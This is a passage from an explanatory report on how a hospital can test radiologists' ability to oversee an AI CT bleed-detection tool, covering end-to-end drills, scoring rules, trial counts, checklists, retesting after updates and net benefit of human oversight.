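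### Why separate rates can't simply be multiplied

The calculation for the CT tool works because each rate after the first applies only to bleeds that passed the earlier steps. Separate tests don't produce such rates, because a detection test and an intervention drill use different cases, and the drill may include situations the radiologist would never have noticed at work.

Suppose a radiologist passes each of two steps in 80 out of 100 cases. If the 20 failures at each step occur in the same cases, the radiologist passes both steps in 80 cases. If they occur in different cases, there are 40 cases with a failure, and the radiologist passes both steps in only 60. Multiplying gives 64, which is right only if the failures are unrelated. In general, for success rates a and b,

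a + b − 1 ≤ chance of passing both ≤ the smaller of a and b,

and the lower limit is zero if a + b is less than 1.

The uncertainty grows with more steps. If the four rates in the CT example came from four separate tests, the overall success rate could be anything from 0.35 to 0.70. A hospital that reported 0.48 would be claiming more precision than its tests support.

Multiplying the separate scores is likely to give a figure that is too low in some cases and too high in others. A faint bleed is both hard to notice and easy to dismiss as harmless, so failures at those steps will tend to fall on the same scans, and the true figure will be higher than the product. But a radiologist who notices a faulty queue late has less time to fix it, and would score better at acting in a separate drill that starts with a fresh clock than they would in practice.

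Multiplying group averages can also give the wrong success rate, so the hospital should combine each person's scores before averaging across the group. Suppose half of the radiologists score 0.9 on both detection and intervention, and the other half score 0.5 on both. The group averages are both 0.7, which multiply to 0.49, or 49%. If each person's failures at the two steps are unrelated, the stronger half succeeds in 81% of cases and the weaker half in 25%, so the true average is 53%. If the radiologists who scored 0.9 on detection scored 0.5 on intervention, and vice versa, the group averages would still be 0.7, but the true average would be 45%.

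The best solution is an end-to-end drill, in which the radiologist goes through all the steps on the same cases and the tester records where each attempt fails. If the tester seeds 40 errors, the radiologist might notice 28, interpret 25 of those correctly, decide to overrule the tool on 20 and correct 19. The overall success rate is 19 out of 40, or about 48%, and calculating it requires no assumption about how the steps are related.

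The drill tests the later steps less. In this example, only 20 cases reach the last step, so the drill provides weak evidence about it. Separate tests are still useful for finding out why someone fails and for practising rare actions, such as stopping the tool. The end-to-end result is the better basis for deciding whether the radiologist may oversee the tool.

### Averages, minimums and the chain

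Any rule for combining several scores into one decision reflects a view of which high scores can make up for which low ones. The table compares three invented radiologists. For simplicity, the scores for later steps apply only to cases that passed the earlier ones.

| Radiologist | Notice | Interpret | Decide | Act | Average | Lowest score | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
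| G | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| H | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

H has the best average, only G passes if the hospital requires at least 0.75 at every step, and F corrects the most errors.

Averaging is the worst of these rules for oversight because a high score on one ability can offset a low score on another. H recognises every error but fails to correct 60% of them, and the average hides this. Noticing an error does not help the patient if the radiologist never corrects it.

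Minimum scores prevent this and show each person what to improve. But they can reject F and accept G, who lets more errors through. Good people can also fail by chance. Someone with a 90% chance of passing each of four unrelated tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Allowing resits helps such people, but it also helps weak ones, since someone with a 30% chance of passing a test has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

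The chain comes closest to measuring whether oversight achieves its purpose, which is to stop errors from causing harm. However, it covers only cases where the AI is wrong, so the hospital also needs a limit on how often operators object when the AI is right.

A sensible rule would combine an end-to-end success rate with a few minimum scores. The hospital would set these minimums for actions that the end-to-end drill rarely tests but where failure could be disastrous, such as bringing the tool to a safe state. It would use the remaining scores to choose training. This resembles the NRC's approach, in which a candidate who fails a second critical task fails regardless of the other grades.

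The hospital also has to justify the numbers it chooses. The NRC lists four bases for a criterion in control room tests: an engineering requirement, a comparison with one existing system, a comparison with many earlier systems, and expert judgement. For the CT tool, the 30-minute limit on the queue is a requirement. The share of bleeds that radiologists found before the hospital had the tool allows a comparison with an existing system. Expert judgement may be unavoidable for a new kind of AI, but a criterion based on it is the easiest to change after the hospital has seen who failed.

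### How many trials are enough

If an overseer has to succeed at least 95% of the time, a handful of successful drills proves little. The number of trials without a failure that supports such a claim follows from

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(claimed success rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% success rate and 95% confidence, n is 59. Someone who succeeds in exactly 95% of trials has less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 without a failure.

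| Claimed success rate | Trials needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |

By the same calculation, a perfect 15 out of 15 in the smallest test the FDA recommends supports only the claim that the success rate is at least 82%.

A test that allows no failures also fails many good overseers. A radiologist with a true success rate of 98% has only about a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. If the hospital instead allowed one failure in 93 trials, a pass would support the same claim, and this radiologist's chance of passing would rise to about 44%. A test has to be long to pass most good overseers and still fail most poor ones.

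Fifty-nine trials would take too long for many tasks. At 30 minutes each, 59 queue drills would take almost 30 hours per radiologist, so most of the intervention trials would have to come from a shorter computer task. The calculation is of little use for detection, because radiologists who catch 70% of the tool's errors will never pass a test that requires 95% success. The hospital should instead estimate their catch rate and decide whether it is high enough.

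The trials also have to match the claim. If 59 radiologists each pass one drill, the manufacturer can reasonably claim that at least 95% of first attempts by similar radiologists would succeed, but it learns little about any one of them. If one radiologist passes 59 drills, the hospital learns about that person but not about their colleagues. In either case, if all 59 drills use versions of the same easy fault, the results show only that people can handle that fault.

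### Checklists and empirical tests

Most organisations won't want to run hundreds of trials when a checklist is much cheaper, and existing guidance relies heavily on checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. It classifies each check as a control, which concerns processes and documents, or a test, which measures what the system does. All seven checks for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs exist. The checks for technical robustness, by contrast, include stress tests and simulated attacks.

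One of the seven checks is to assess whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. That sounds like something to test, and calling it a control makes it easy for an assessor to accept a job description as sufficient evidence. Buscemi and colleagues regard controls and tests as complementary and don't claim that their list is complete, so an assessor could add a test without departing from their method.

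Langer and colleagues note that a reliable conclusion often takes several empirical studies. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if its results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but a checklist can produce a clear but wrong result, as could have happened with the Polish system that sorted job seekers.

Basing the amount of testing on the risk would be safer. A checklist should always come first, because testing a radiologist is pointless if they have no authority to overrule the tool. If an undetected error could cause serious or irreversible harm, an empirical test should follow even when every item on the checklist is met. For lower risks, the organisation could rely on the checklist and occasional seeded errors.

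Testing is harder for small organisations because most of the work is the same however many people take the test. If experts need 80 hours to prepare a set of scans with known diagnoses, that is two hours per radiologist at a hospital with 40 radiologists, but 40 hours per radiologist at a clinic with two. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about compliance may be worst for small businesses without a compliance department, and could discourage them from using AI.

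The manufacturer could reduce this burden by supplying test cases, a practice mode and results from its own participants. Clinics that use the same tool could also share a test set and pool their results. Each clinic would still need a short local test, since its scanners, patients and workload may differ from those in the manufacturer's study. With only two radiologists, even a good local test gives imprecise results, so the clinic should rely more on safeguards that don't depend on one person's score, such as sending uncertain scans to a larger hospital.

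### When to test again

Software updates raise the cost further, and regulators differ on which ones require new tests with people. The FDA recommends basing the decision on a risk analysis and allows a manufacturer to retest only what the change affects. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain the rules that the FDA has applied since August 2026. In one of their examples, a company changes the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, but not its interface, users or training. The company has to submit a summary and a justification, but no new human factors test data.

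This makes sense for testing whether people can operate the device. It isn't enough for testing oversight, because the tool's errors can change even when its controls don't.

The NRC's broader criteria for control rooms call for a new validation when a change affects people's tasks, makes the tasks more demanding or could degrade performance through its effects on displays and procedures. The validation's objectives should cover any performance that the change affects, even if the displays stay the same. A minor change with little effect on workload or errors may not need a new validation.

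When a hospital reruns its old test scans on a new version of the tool to check whether radiologists' predictions still hold, it can use the same results to decide whether to retest detection. It would usually need to retest intervention only if the controls or procedures had changed. Staff changes also matter, because a new radiologist needs an individual test and a new clinical lead may change how quickly the department responds to a request to stop the tool.

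### Whether the overseer improves on the AI alone

Even an overseer with good scores may not make the results safer. The final check is therefore to compare the AI's original outputs with the outputs after human oversight, on cases where somebody can establish the right answer.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments on people and AI working together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do well when people alone were better than the AI, and badly when the AI alone was better.

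Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems are now old, but Fernandes and colleagues' law school test experiment and the study of US judges who overrode an algorithm support the same conclusion. As AI systems improve, people will probably find it harder to improve on the systems' average accuracy.

None of this research selected people by testing their ability to oversee AI, so it doesn't show how much a carefully chosen overseer would add. A few judges did better than the algorithm, which suggests that selection could make a real difference. The comparison in the 2024 review is also stricter than oversight requires, because an overseer who improves on the AI alone reduces errors even if a person working without AI would have done better.

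The result of the comparison depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose radiologists correct 48% of the CT tool's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test with 200 scans, 20% of outputs wrong | 40 | 19 | 2 | 17 fewer errors |
| Routine work with 1,000 scans, 2% wrong | 20 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
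| After a faulty update, 1,000 scans, 10% wrong | 100 | 48 | 9 | 39 fewer errors |

The same radiologists look very useful in the test but useless in routine work. The hospital therefore has to recalculate the test results using the tool's error rate in practice, and allow for radiologists catching a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

The last row is a reason not to abandon oversight just because it makes no difference in a normal month. Part of an overseer's job is to protect patients when the tool gets worse, and an average over normal months would miss that benefit. The hospital should run the comparison twice, once with the tool in its usual state and once with a deliberately degraded version.

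The errors also differ in how much harm they do. If each corrected error is a missed bleed and each introduced error is a false alarm that costs a colleague ten minutes, the radiologists are worth having even in routine work. The better measure is

net benefit = harm prevented by corrections − harm caused by wrong changes.

The hospital should set the weights before it sees the results. If the net benefit is still negative, the hospital could provide more training, limit when radiologists may overrule the tool without a second opinion, or stop using a tool that nobody can oversee well.

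### The tests side by side

The table lists a main test for each ability, plus the end-to-end drill. RAIR is the share of good corrections that an overseer accepts, and RSR is the share of right answers that they keep.

| Ability | Test | Score | Main flaw | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predict where the tool will fail, and interpret its outputs | Brier score and share of questions right | People can pass and still miss errors at work | An update changes the tool's errors or the meaning of its outputs |
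| Detection | Find seeded errors among correct outputs | d′ and c | Errors are more common than in routine work | The type or frequency of errors changes, or the tool has worked well for months |
| Appropriate reliance | Judge each case before and after seeing the output | RAIR and RSR | Judging first can change how people rely on the tool | The tool's accuracy, its display or the order of work changes |
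| Intervention | Correct or stop a simulated fault before a deadline | Share of interventions both in time and correct, with a lower bound | There are few trials, and people improve with practice | Controls, procedures or staffing change, or nobody has had to intervene for months |
| All four together | Go from noticing to correction on the same cases | Share of errors corrected, share of correct outputs wrongly changed, and the step where each attempt failed | Few cases reach the last step | Any of the changes above occurs |
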